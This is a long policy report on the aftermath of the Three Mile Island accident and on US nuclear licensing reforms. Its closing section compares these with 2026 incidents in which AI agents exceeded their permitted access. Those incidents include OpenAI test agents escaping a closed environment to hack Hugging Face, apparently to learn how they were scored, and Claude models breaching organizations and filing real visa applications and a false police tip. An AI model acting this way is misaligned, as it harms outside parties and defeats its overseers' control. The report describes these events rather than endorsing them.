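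In September 1985 the commissioners replaced the 1970 backfitting rule, which had not required them to compare costs with benefits. The staff now had to show in a written analysis that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justified the cost. The analysis also had to consider factors such as radiation doses to workers, lost operating time and the risk that extra equipment would make the plant harder to run.

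As a simplified example of this comparison, suppose a severe accident would expose the public to a combined 5 million rem and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Over 30 years, the expected dose is 15,000 rem. A change that cut the chance by a third would avert 5,000 rem. At $1,000 per rem, the value Hendrie had cited in 1979, the NRC could justify spending up to $5 million on it. If the true chance of an accident were one-tenth as high, the NRC could justify only $500,000. The result therefore depended heavily on estimates of how likely very rare events were.

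The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the 1985 rule in court, and in August 1987 the appeals court in Washington struck down all of it in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The court explained that the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to ensure adequate protection of the public whatever the cost. The NRC could also require safety measures beyond that level, and for those it could weigh the cost. The rule did not clearly separate the two, so the NRC might have rejected something necessary for adequate protection because it was too expensive.

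The NRC issued a revised version in June 1988.

| Reason for a backfit | 1985 rule | 1988 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements | No cost test | No cost test |
| Ensure adequate protection | Cost might count | Cost cannot count |
| Add safety beyond adequate protection | Substantial gain that justifies the cost | Substantial gain that justifies the cost |

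The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the NRC had never defined adequate protection. This time the court upheld the rule. Its 1989 decision let the agency decide case by case what adequate protection required. The commissioners had adopted safety goals in 1986, which partly answered Pigford's complaint. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. But the goals did not define adequate protection, so the commissioners could still decide whether cost counted by classifying a backfit as necessary for adequate protection or as going beyond it.

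The NRC's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident shows how much this choice mattered. In 2012 the commissioners decided that equipment to cool reactors during a long loss of power was necessary for adequate protection, and they ordered it without a cost test. The staff then recommended filtered vents for 31 reactors as an improvement beyond adequate protection. Their calculations did not show that the benefits exceeded the cost, so they relied partly on benefits they could not express in dollars. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in 2013 but put off a decision on filters, then dropped the idea in 2015. Filtered vents were one of the items the industry had most feared in the 1980 Action Plan.

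The NRC also adopted Lee's proposal for a single license, creating the combined license in 1989 under a set of rules called Part 52. Congress confirmed it in 1992. The license was meant to settle the design before a utility spent most of its money, and settling it early protected the owner from new demands by the NRC. But it also made the owner's own corrections harder. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the license worked poorly for Vogtle 3 and 4, the first reactors built with one. About 180 small but necessary design changes came up during construction, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

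### Oversight based on risk

The backfit rule did less to restrain inspectors. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin studied the NRC and found that inspectors often asked for more than the regulations required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41 percent reported that the agency had retaliated when a plant refused a request. Several utilities had paid for the study, but the NRC's inspector general found a related problem in 1995. Inspectors were supposed to concentrate on what mattered most for safety, but they had no clear idea how. In 1997 Congress's audit office made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was letting some plants decline without making them correct known problems.

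In July 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight more on risk and results. The agency tested a new system at eight reactors and adopted it in 2000 as the Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC now gives each inspection finding a color based on its importance to safety. Green means the problem raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in a million, and red means it raises it by more than 1 in 10,000, with white and yellow in between. A plant with more serious findings gets more inspections, so the NRC has less reason to pursue small violations at a well-run plant.

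Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new system. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The plant's ratings had not indicated serious trouble, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by about six weeks. The agency later rated the finding red. The new system could measure a fault's importance after someone had found it, but finding faults still depended on people checking the right places.

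### What remains from 1979 and what would change

Much of the system built after the accident is still in force. Large reactors need both emergency planning zones, and the 1987 rule on governments that refuse to take part in emergency planning still applies. Crews train on simulators, and resident inspectors work at every plant. The list of accident-related design requirements in 10 CFR 50.34(f), which once applied to only six applications, now also covers new designs under Part 52.

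Two recent decisions led the NRC to review this system. The ADVANCE Act, passed with bipartisan support in 2024, required the agency to license reactors more efficiently and to say in its mission statement that it would not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and called for a complete revision of its rules within 18 months. The table lists the changes most relevant to the post-accident system as of late 2026.

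| Requirement or practice | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that officials can protect the public in an emergency | Kept | Proposed rule, July 2026 |
| Emergency zones, public warnings and exercises | More flexibility, according to a reactor's risk | Proposed rule, July 2026 |
| Accident-related design list, 10 CFR 50.34(f) | None named in the July proposal's summary | In force |
| Rule on proving that equipment survives an accident | New definition of the events to consider | Proposed rule, July 2026 |
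| Changes the NRC orders during construction | Higher threshold for approved standard designs | Proposed rule, July 2026 |
| Inspections under the Reactor Oversight Process | Less time on matters of low safety significance | Proposed by staff, June 2025 |
| Environmental assessments for emergency planning exemptions | No longer needed | Final, effective 29 April 2026 |
| Contested licensing hearings | Deadlines of 6, 12 or 18 months | Final, published 3 November 2026 |
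| Reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Simpler role | Final rule, November 2026 |

Most of the July changes come from one document, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in the document's 553 pages. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, hoped the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The agency expects the measures to save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year.

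The emergency planning proposal could have the largest effect on disputes like those that delayed Shoreham and Seabrook. In 2023 the NRC gave small reactors and other new designs the option of a planning zone based on the radiation dose an accident could cause. If the dose would be low enough beyond the site boundary, the zone can end there, and the license does not depend on an off-site plan. According to Power Magazine, the new proposal would open this approach to every reactor and relax some requirements for warning systems and for exercises before a plant starts. A county next to a small reactor might then be unable to hold up its license by refusing to help with an off-site plan. A large reactor would probably still need a zone that extends beyond the site boundary, and therefore some help from local officials.

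The environmental change is narrower. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) explains that an owner can now seek an exemption from emergency planning requirements without an environmental assessment. The NRC must still decide whether to grant it. The agency proposed this rule in July 2024, before the executive order.

The new hearing rule goes further than the changes of 1981. Boards used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review before starting a hearing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), a hearing will now start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an issue. The agency wants hearings to end no later than the staff review. The most complex cases, which include most applications to build or run a new kind of reactor, get 18 months. National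 Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC dropped a proposal that would have made parties argue the merits of an issue before learning whether the board would hear it. That proposal resembled the 1981 plan to make intervenors produce evidence early. The new rule applies to cases announced on or after 3 December 2026.

The NRC's final rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) also relaxed the requirements for hearings the agency must hold even when nobody objects to a license. The change to the advisory committee resembles the Kemeny Commission's advice to let the committee choose its cases. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) lists that change among its related news.

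Three Mile Island's Unit 1 closed in 2019, and its owner, Constellation, now wants to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* lists an emergency plan among the approvals Constellation needs. The company met the commission in April 2025 about reinstating the plan.

### Speed and public confidence

The nuclear industry argues that faster licensing need not reduce safety. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued in its recommendations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that simpler hearings and inspections would free people to work on the most serious risks. Nieh made a similar case in the NRC's *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026), saying that the rules had "not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs."

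The history of risk assessment offers some support for this view. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 government study of reactor risk, had identified the type of accident that later happened at TMI-2 and concluded that its health effects would probably be small. The NRC's rules at the time focused more on large pipe breaks. An agency that had ranked accidents by risk might have paid more attention to small leaks and operator errors.

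But some licensing became faster before most of the new rules were final. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 percent under budget. Better management and enough reviewers may therefore achieve much of what the industry wants. For this reason, Longstreth and colleagues, who support more nuclear power, recommend narrow changes over a sweeping rewrite. They also warn that agencies without enough staff get around short deadlines by delaying the official start of a review. The 1981 delay estimates had a similar weakness, because changing one date could make the NRC look faster than it was.

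The industry's plan to shift people toward the most serious risks depends on having reviewers who can recognize those risks, and staffing is already a concern. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks," according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE*. The White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time staff in fiscal year 2027.

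Public confidence also depends on whether the NRC appears independent, as the breakup of the AEC showed. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, worried that Trump's dismissal of Commissioner Christopher Hanson could weaken public support for it. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports that the Supreme Court has since upheld the president's power to remove members of independent agencies in some circumstances. A commissioner who expects to be fired for an unwelcome vote may find it harder to refuse a license.

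Critics saw a related danger in a final rule of October 2026 that lets companies reuse data from reactors tested by the Energy and Defense Departments. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the rule. Some commenters feared that the NRC would rely on the departments' judgment, or that secrecy would keep the public from checking the data. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and hold applicants to the same safety requirements, and it added a section to the rule to make this clear.

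Longstreth and colleagues think new companies make the regulator's independence more important. A start-up that will go bankrupt without a working demonstration has a reason to take risks that an established utility would avoid. Even an accident that harmed nobody could set back the other companies. The industry therefore benefits from a regulator that can delay a weak project.

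## How much of the decline in reactor building the accident caused

U.S. reactor orders had collapsed several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which coincided with a second oil shock and came shortly before interest rates reached about 20 percent. In the years after 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors and abandoned dozens that they had already begun. This timing makes it easy to believe that the accident and the rules that followed it ended reactor building in the United States, and efforts to loosen the NRC's rules often start from that belief.

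The decline has three main explanations. The accident may have caused it by turning the public against nuclear power and leading the NRC to add expensive requirements. Utilities may have stopped building because demand for electricity grew slowly and borrowing was expensive. Or reactors may have become too expensive because companies designed and managed them badly. All three could be partly true, but each implies different timing for the changes in orders, cancellations and costs.

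| Explanation | Orders | Cancellations | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accident and its rules | Fall after March 1979 | Jump after March 1979, mostly among unfinished plants | Jump at plants unfinished in 1979 |
| Slow demand and expensive borrowing | Fall from about 1974 | Begin in the mid-1970s and peak when interest rates do | Rise through interest and deliberate delay |
| Poor design and management | Fall as overruns become known | Fall mostly on the worst-run projects | Rise well before 1979 and vary widely among plants under the same rules |

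### Orders and cancellations

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, the year before the accident, and they later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident therefore cannot have caused the fall in orders, and at most it prevented a recovery.

Cancellations are harder to interpret. Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013) found that 40 percent of the reactors US utilities canceled between 1960 and 2010 were canceled before the accident. An earlier and longer version, Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (2011), explains how they combined their own database of reactors with the NRC's records of cancellations. They concluded that other problems together affected new orders more than the accident did, including slow demand, high interest rates, an industry that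 had expanded before it had enough experience, and competition from independent power companies.

The accident can have caused at most 60 percent of the cancellations, since the other 40 percent came before it. But the count does not show how many of the later cancellations would have happened anyway.

In a working paper, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) object that the count also doesn't show a change in what utilities were canceling. Utilities had canceled only three reactors after construction had begun before the accident, but they canceled 32 such reactors between 1980 and 1984. Canceling a reactor that exists only on paper costs little, but canceling one under construction means writing off money already spent, so something had clearly become worse for the owners of unfinished plants. The accident is one possible cause, and interest rates, which peaked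 in 1980 and 1981, are another.

The evidence on demand is stronger because demand growth slowed before the accident. US electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year from about 1960 to the early 1970s, but by the late 1970s it was growing by about 3 percent. Over ten years, roughly the time it took to build a plant, 7 percent growth nearly doubles demand, while 3 percent growth adds about a third. A utility that had planned for the faster rate would therefore need about a third less capacity than it had expected.

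The surplus shows up in the reserve margin, the percentage by which a utility's generating capacity exceeds its highest demand. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent. By Koomey and Hultman's figures, the national margin rose to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. Even a spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum, which had reason to blame regulators, told a journalist that utilities "suddenly found that they were overcommitted" after the 1973 oil embargo.

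A surplus also gave utilities a reason to slow construction. Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization*, found that reactors were built faster when future economic growth was higher. They also found faster construction when oil prices were high, which fits the US case less well, because oil was very expensive in 1979 and 1980, when many American projects were slowing down.

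Poberejsky and Gex make the strongest case that the accident caused the decline. They estimate that the United States could have had about 200 more reactors today without the accident. They used a method called synthetic control, which combines other countries into a weighted average whose past resembles that of the country under study. The method estimates an event's effect from the gap that opens between the country and this average after the event.

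The method works only if nothing else around 1979 affected reactor building in the United States alone. That is doubtful, because the country had dozens of separate utilities, plenty of coal and a large surplus of generating capacity, and its reactor orders had already collapsed.

The estimate also looks too high given the projects that existed. In November 1978 the country had 211 reactors running, under construction or planned. If utilities had finished all of them and closed none, they would have had about 100 more than the actual peak of 112 operable reactors in 1990. The other 100 in the estimate would have had to come from new orders, which had almost stopped. The paper also suggests that reactors would have become about three times as powerful, or roughly 3,000 megawatts each, but no country has built one much larger than 1,700 megawatts.

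### What made reactors expensive

Costs were rising fast before the accident. According to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, costs rose by 190 percent across the 48 reactors that companies began building between 1967 and 1978 and finished before Three Mile Island. Rules written after the accident cannot have caused any of that increase. Costs rose by between 50 and 200 percent for the 51 reactors that companies finished after the accident.

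The most detailed statistical study of the period is the US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published in 1986. It covered 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 and due to operate by the end of 1986. The total cost of a reactor, in 1982 dollars, rose from about $700 per kilowatt of capacity for those begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975.

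The study split this increase into two parts. The first is "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it instantly, so it covers only labor, materials and equipment. The second comes from interest and from prices that rise faster than general inflation during construction. About three-quarters of the increase was in overnight cost, so high interest rates explain only a small part of it. One reason is that inflation exceeded the interest rate on construction loans in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Interest rates probably mattered more to owners deciding whether to finish a plant, since real rates were very high after 1981.

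For 67 of the reactors, the researchers then used regression, which estimates how cost varies with one factor while holding the others constant. The main results were:

- a plant begun one year later had about 9 percent higher overnight cost;
- a 1 percent longer construction time went with about 1.2 percent higher overnight cost;
- a utility that managed its own construction paid about 35 percent less than one that hired an outside manager;
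- outside contractors did not build more cheaply as they gained experience.

The first two results leave the main question open. The researchers used the starting date as a proxy for the number of regulations in force, but anything else that changed steadily over those years would produce the same pattern. They used construction time as a proxy for new rules introduced during the work, but it also reflects idle workers, poor planning and low morale. They acknowledged that their data could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management. They also left out plants due after 1986, including some of the slowest, and had to estimate the final cost of eight others.

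The differences between plants of the same age are more informative, because those plants faced roughly the same rules. Duke Power, which managed its own construction, began McGuire 2 in 1970 or 1971 and finished it after the accident at an overnight cost of $808 per kilowatt. Other utilities began Fermi 2 and Limerick 1 in the same two years and also finished them after the accident, at $2,600 and $2,834 per kilowatt. National rules alone can't explain a difference of more than three to one. But utilities that managed their own projects may have been better companies in other ways, so the others might not have saved 35 percent by changing who managed construction.

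Utilities also underestimated their costs long before 1979. They expected the reactors they began in 1968 and 1969 to have an average overnight cost, which excludes interest, of $361 per kilowatt, but the actual average was $1,062. Koomey and Hultman note that companies began building many reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. Construction crews then had to redo work as engineers finished the drawings, whether or not the NRC had changed its requirements.

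There is still good evidence that the accident made construction slower and more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 61 cost categories for one standard Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987. The reactor design stayed the same over that period, and 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

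They also measured how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour. The rate dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, and over the whole period they studied it fell five or six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally. The timing fits the accident explanation, because after the accident the NRC demanded more documents and checks on how companies built their plants and placed inspectors at the sites.

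But the same study also supports the management explanation. In a survey it cites, construction workers at six nuclear plants were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. More than a quarter of that lost time came from a lack of tools and materials, which safety rules would not ordinarily cause.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the rising cost of the containment building. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work. This figure covers only the building's direct construction costs, which were 3 or 4 percent of the cost of a whole plant in 1976 and 1987. The researchers also had to use their own judgment to assign changes to causes. About 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design.

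Comparisons with other countries also make it hard to separate the accident's effect from other causes. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organization, compares 91 US reactors with 66 in France. The most expensive US reactors were under construction at the time of the accident. Some took 13 to 17 years to build and cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. French costs rose much less. This is consistent with the accident having raised US costs, but France also had one national utility building standard designs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* makes the same point about South Korea, where a single utility owned every plant and costs fell continuously.

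Regulation and cost are also hard to treat as separate explanations, because some of the cost of a safety rule is money that should have been spent on the plant already. In *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, Cooper considers the conflict between safety and economics the central problem of the American nuclear industry throughout its history. He also suggested to Koomey and Hultman that the accident may have forced companies to obey older rules they had been able to ignore. In that case, the expense would have come from rules that predated the accident, and the accident would have determined only when utilities paid it.

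### Beaver Valley's two reactors

Beaver Valley, a plant northwest of Pittsburgh, has two reactors of almost the same size. In their 2026 history of NRC reform, Longstreth and colleagues use them to illustrate the delays after the accident. Unit 1 received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating license in July 1976, about six years later. Unit 2 received its permit in May 1974 and its license in August 1987, about thirteen years later. The Energy Information Administration put the overnight cost at $1,037 per kilowatt for Unit 1 and $3,697 for Unit 2, though the Unit 2 figure was partly an estimate because that reactor was unfinished.

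If construction had gone as fast at Unit 2 as at Unit 1, Unit 2 would have been ready for its license in June 1980. The NRC resumed full-power licensing that August, so the pause itself would have delayed Unit 2 by about two months. It does not explain the other seven years of the difference.

The federal regression results give a rough idea of what else was involved. Unit 2 started about four years later, which at 9 percent a year would raise its cost by a factor of 1.41. Its time from permit to license was 159 months instead of 73, and at 1.2 percent for each 1 percent of extra time, this would raise its cost by a factor of about 2.5. In the other direction, the study found that the first reactor at a site cost 41 percent more than later ones, so Unit 2 should have been cheaper by a factor of 1.41. Together these give

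1.41 × 2.5 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 2.5,

or about $2,600 per kilowatt. The reported cost was still about $1,100 higher.

Almost all of the predicted increase comes from the long construction time, whose causes the study could not separate. New safety requirements lengthened the work, but the owners also had little reason to hurry, because they were selling electricity in a region whose steel industry was collapsing. In January 1980 the same group of utilities canceled four other reactors.

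Work on the two reactors at LaSalle, in Illinois, began between 1972 and 1974, about when work began on Beaver Valley 2, and also finished after the accident. The LaSalle reactors cost $1,337 and $874 per kilowatt. The average, about $1,100, is close to the cost of Beaver Valley 1, which had operated for almost three years before the accident. Someone who compared LaSalle with Beaver Valley 1 could conclude that Three Mile Island had hardly mattered.

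### What investors and the public thought

Stock prices can help separate the accident's effect from the effects of slow demand and cost overruns. Investors already knew about both problems by March 1979, so share prices should have reflected them. A sudden fall after the accident would therefore measure what the accident added.

Economists test this with an event study. They use past data to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that from what happened:

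abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b describe the company's usual behavior. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) and Hill and Schneeweis (1983) both applied this kind of analysis to electric utilities. They found that companies with nuclear plants lost more than companies without them. Investors evidently thought the accident had made nuclear plants less valuable, even at utilities that had nothing to do with Three Mile Island.

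These studies cannot show how many reactors the accident stopped. A utility's shares might fall because investors expected expensive new equipment, long shutdowns or higher interest on its debt, but the utility could bear all of these and still finish its plants. If state regulators let a utility pass some of the cost on to customers, the fall in its share price would also understate the total loss.

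Polls show a large change in public opinion. The two series in the table repeated their questions in the same words.

| Question | Before | April 1979 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and The New York Times: approve of building more nuclear plants | 69 percent, July 1977 | 46 percent | 34 percent, 1986; 57 percent, 2008; 43 percent, March 2011 |
| Gallup: cut back operations until stricter safety rules are in place | 40 percent, June 1976 | 66 percent | 55 percent, January 1980 |

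The earlier polls were taken almost two and three years before the accident, so some of the change may have happened before March 1979. The Gallup figures suggest that part of the alarm faded within a year, but approval of new plants did not return to its old level. Rosa and Dunlap (1994) reviewed three decades of polls and found that opposition grew again in the early 1980s, several years before the Chernobyl accident pushed approval down to 34 percent.

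Public opinion does not explain the fall in orders, because utilities almost stopped ordering reactors between 1975 and 1978, when most Americans still wanted more of them. The change in opinion mattered more afterward, when it made opposing a nearly finished plant politically safer for a governor or a county legislature.

### Why an accident strengthens existing opponents

Political scientists have tried to explain why some accidents change policy much more than others. Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power as one of their main cases in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argue that a small group of officials, companies and legislators can control policy on a subject for years if the public views it favorably and the people making decisions continue to support it. They call this a policy monopoly. For nuclear power, it included the AEC, the reactor manufacturers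 and the congressional committee on atomic energy.

Such a monopoly can break down quickly. Critics inside it begin to disagree publicly, press coverage becomes less favorable, and opponents take their case to courts, states and other congressional committees. Each new setting gives them another chance to win, and each victory brings more unfavorable coverage. Baumgartner and Jones found that coverage of nuclear power had turned against it years before 1979. In their account, the industry had already lost control of its own regulation when the accident happened.

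In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) studied the accident as a focusing event. He defined this as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm, or could cause greater harm, to a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The timing matters because the industry and its regulators lose their usual advantage of knowing about a problem first.

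Opponents who already have lawyers, experts and a proposal can make much more use of an accident than people who have only just become worried. Before the Three Mile Island accident, intervenors at the plant's licensing hearing had called the local evacuation plans unworkable. The accident gave them evidence and a larger audience, and it brought in people with the power to act on their argument, such as members of Congress and state governors.

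Birkland also found that nuclear accidents had a more ambiguous effect than oil spills. A spill leaves oil on beaches and birds, while the harm at Three Mile Island was mostly invisible. Supporters of nuclear power could say the containment had worked, and opponents that the country had been lucky. This ambiguity may help explain why Congress held so many hearings but refused to impose a moratorium.

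The two theories fit the record well, but both were written after the outcome was known. They explain how an accident can help opponents, but they don't predict how many plants it will stop. Some statistical evidence suggests that opposition affected costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in places with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, while coal plants did not. Its author considered this only suggestive, because the samples were small and there was no direct measure of local opposition.

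### Browns Ferry and Fukushima

The fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975 was a serious accident, but it did not stop licensing. The plant's two finished reactors stayed shut for about eighteen months afterward. Between 1976 and 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued 37 construction permits and 15 full-power licenses, including a full-power license for a third reactor at Browns Ferry. The agency did stop licensing for several months in 1976, but because of a court ruling on nuclear waste.

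The fire was easier to manage politically than Three Mile Island. The fuel was not damaged, nobody had to leave home, and operators brought the reactor under control the same day. The cause was also easy to understand, so the NRC could tell utilities to separate and protect their cables without first reexamining operator behavior or its accident analyses. At Three Mile Island, officials were uncertain for days in front of a national audience, and Denton did not know which lessons would apply to the next plant.

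Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, publicized the fire, and Koomey and Hultman count it among the events that damaged the industry's credibility. It made a later accident harder to dismiss as an isolated event, but it did not give opponents new power over licenses comparable to what they gained from the emergency planning rule of 1980.

Fukushima was far worse than either American accident. Three reactors melted down in March 2011 after a tsunami cut off their power, and about 170,000 people left the surrounding area. Japan suspended operation of all its reactors within about a year, and Germany returned to an early phase-out of nuclear power. In the United States, the NRC still approved Vogtle 3 and 4 in February 2012, by a vote of four to one. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted no because the license did not require the owner to make all the safety changes prompted by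 Fukushima before running the reactors.

One reason is that the accident happened abroad, to older reactors, after a tsunami of a kind that could not reach most American sites. Another is that the NRC had developed a way to apply the lessons of an accident without stopping licensing. It appointed a task force, then ordered changes at existing plants, and it could apply later requirements to Vogtle during construction. In 1979 it had put licenses on hold while it worked out the new requirements.

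American politics had also changed. Both the Bush and Obama administrations had supported new reactors, and the organizations that fought Seabrook and Shoreham had lost members and attention. Germany had a strong antinuclear party and a phase-out plan that the government had only recently weakened, so opponents there could call for restoring it. Fukushima therefore had very different effects in the two countries, although it damaged no reactors in either.

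US licensing stopped later in 2012, again because of a court ruling about nuclear waste. The NRC issued no combined licenses in 2013 or 2014, then issued ten more between 2015 and 2018. Of the 14 reactors with such licenses, only Vogtle 3 and 4 have entered operation. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs stopped most of the others.

### New orders, unfinished plants and operating plants

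The accident probably made little difference to new orders in the first few years. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1978 and still had far more capacity than they needed in 1984. The accident could have mattered more later in the 1980s, when demand began to catch up with capacity, because memories of it made a new project look riskier. By then, however, utilities could buy power from independent companies instead of building large plants themselves. There is no good estimate of how many reactors they would have ordered without the accident.

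The effect on unfinished plants was larger and easier to see. Poberejsky and Gex count 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, of which utilities finished 52 and canceled 42. Even if the accident had caused all 42 cancellations, that would be about a fifth of the pair's estimate of 200. The true figure must be lower, because some projects had no customers for their power and others were already in serious trouble. Zimmer, for instance, had construction faults unrelated to the accident.

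Utilities also paid more for many of the 52 reactors they finished. Koomey and Hultman found that the shortest construction times rose sharply for plants begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. They suggest that these plants were far enough along in 1979 to make changes expensive, but not close enough to completion to avoid them. Plants begun later could incorporate the new requirements before workers had poured as much concrete. This pattern is more consistent with an effect of the accident than with a general shortage of demand, which should have slowed newer projects at least as much. The evidence is not conclusive, because the shortest times in each year depend on only a few plants.

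Most operating plants stayed open after the accident. The number of operable US reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished their remaining projects, and owners permanently closed only five during the 1980s. Owners had to install new equipment and change how they trained their crews, and some plants lost months of output. But fuel was cheap, and closing a reactor would have meant buying replacement power while still paying off the debt from building it, so even expensive changes were usually worth making.

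## What the AI incidents of 2026 have triggered so far

The Three Mile Island accident most affected plants that were under construction and still needed a license. In the United States, AI companies need no comparable license to train or test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. When some of their systems broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume.

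### What happened

In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, they escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

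METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue" because they were pursuing a goal OpenAI had set, using access OpenAI had given them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute stressed that no human attacker had directed them. These descriptions can both be true, since OpenAI had told the agents to score well and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

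Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organizations during tests. Code from one model ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October. One model was supposed to fill in a practice form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not notice for 72 days.

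In June an OpenAI agent collecting public health data in Australia opened private files on a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The files held general data that the government considered non-sensitive. OpenAI found the breach in August and reported it on 10 September by email to an agency's general inbox, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. Accounts differ on how many government sites the agent entered. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* counts three.

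Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents, and about half reached an outside party. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, whose author helped found a security company and thinks the true number is over 80. The known harm was small, and most of the breaches did not expose personal data. Three Mile Island also did little physical harm, but it led to a large evacuation, and none of the AI incidents disrupted daily life on that scale.

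| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published reports on the Hugging Face breach |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Announced a halt to outside hacking tests and a pause in riskier training |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Began a broader pause covering its most capable models |
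| 29 September | White House and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed an industry-wide investigation |
| 4 October | President Trump | Created the Super Intelligence Force |
| 5 October | New York City Council | Held a hearing on AI risks |
| 9 October | Super Intelligence Force | Demanded immediate disclosure of incidents |
| By 14 October | European Union's AI Office | Opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach |
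| 16 October | Three US security and standards agencies | Published voluntary practices for incidents |
| 5 November | Justice Department | Announced a task force on AI enforcement |
| 10 November | Australian government | Accepted 18 recommendations |

### What the companies paused

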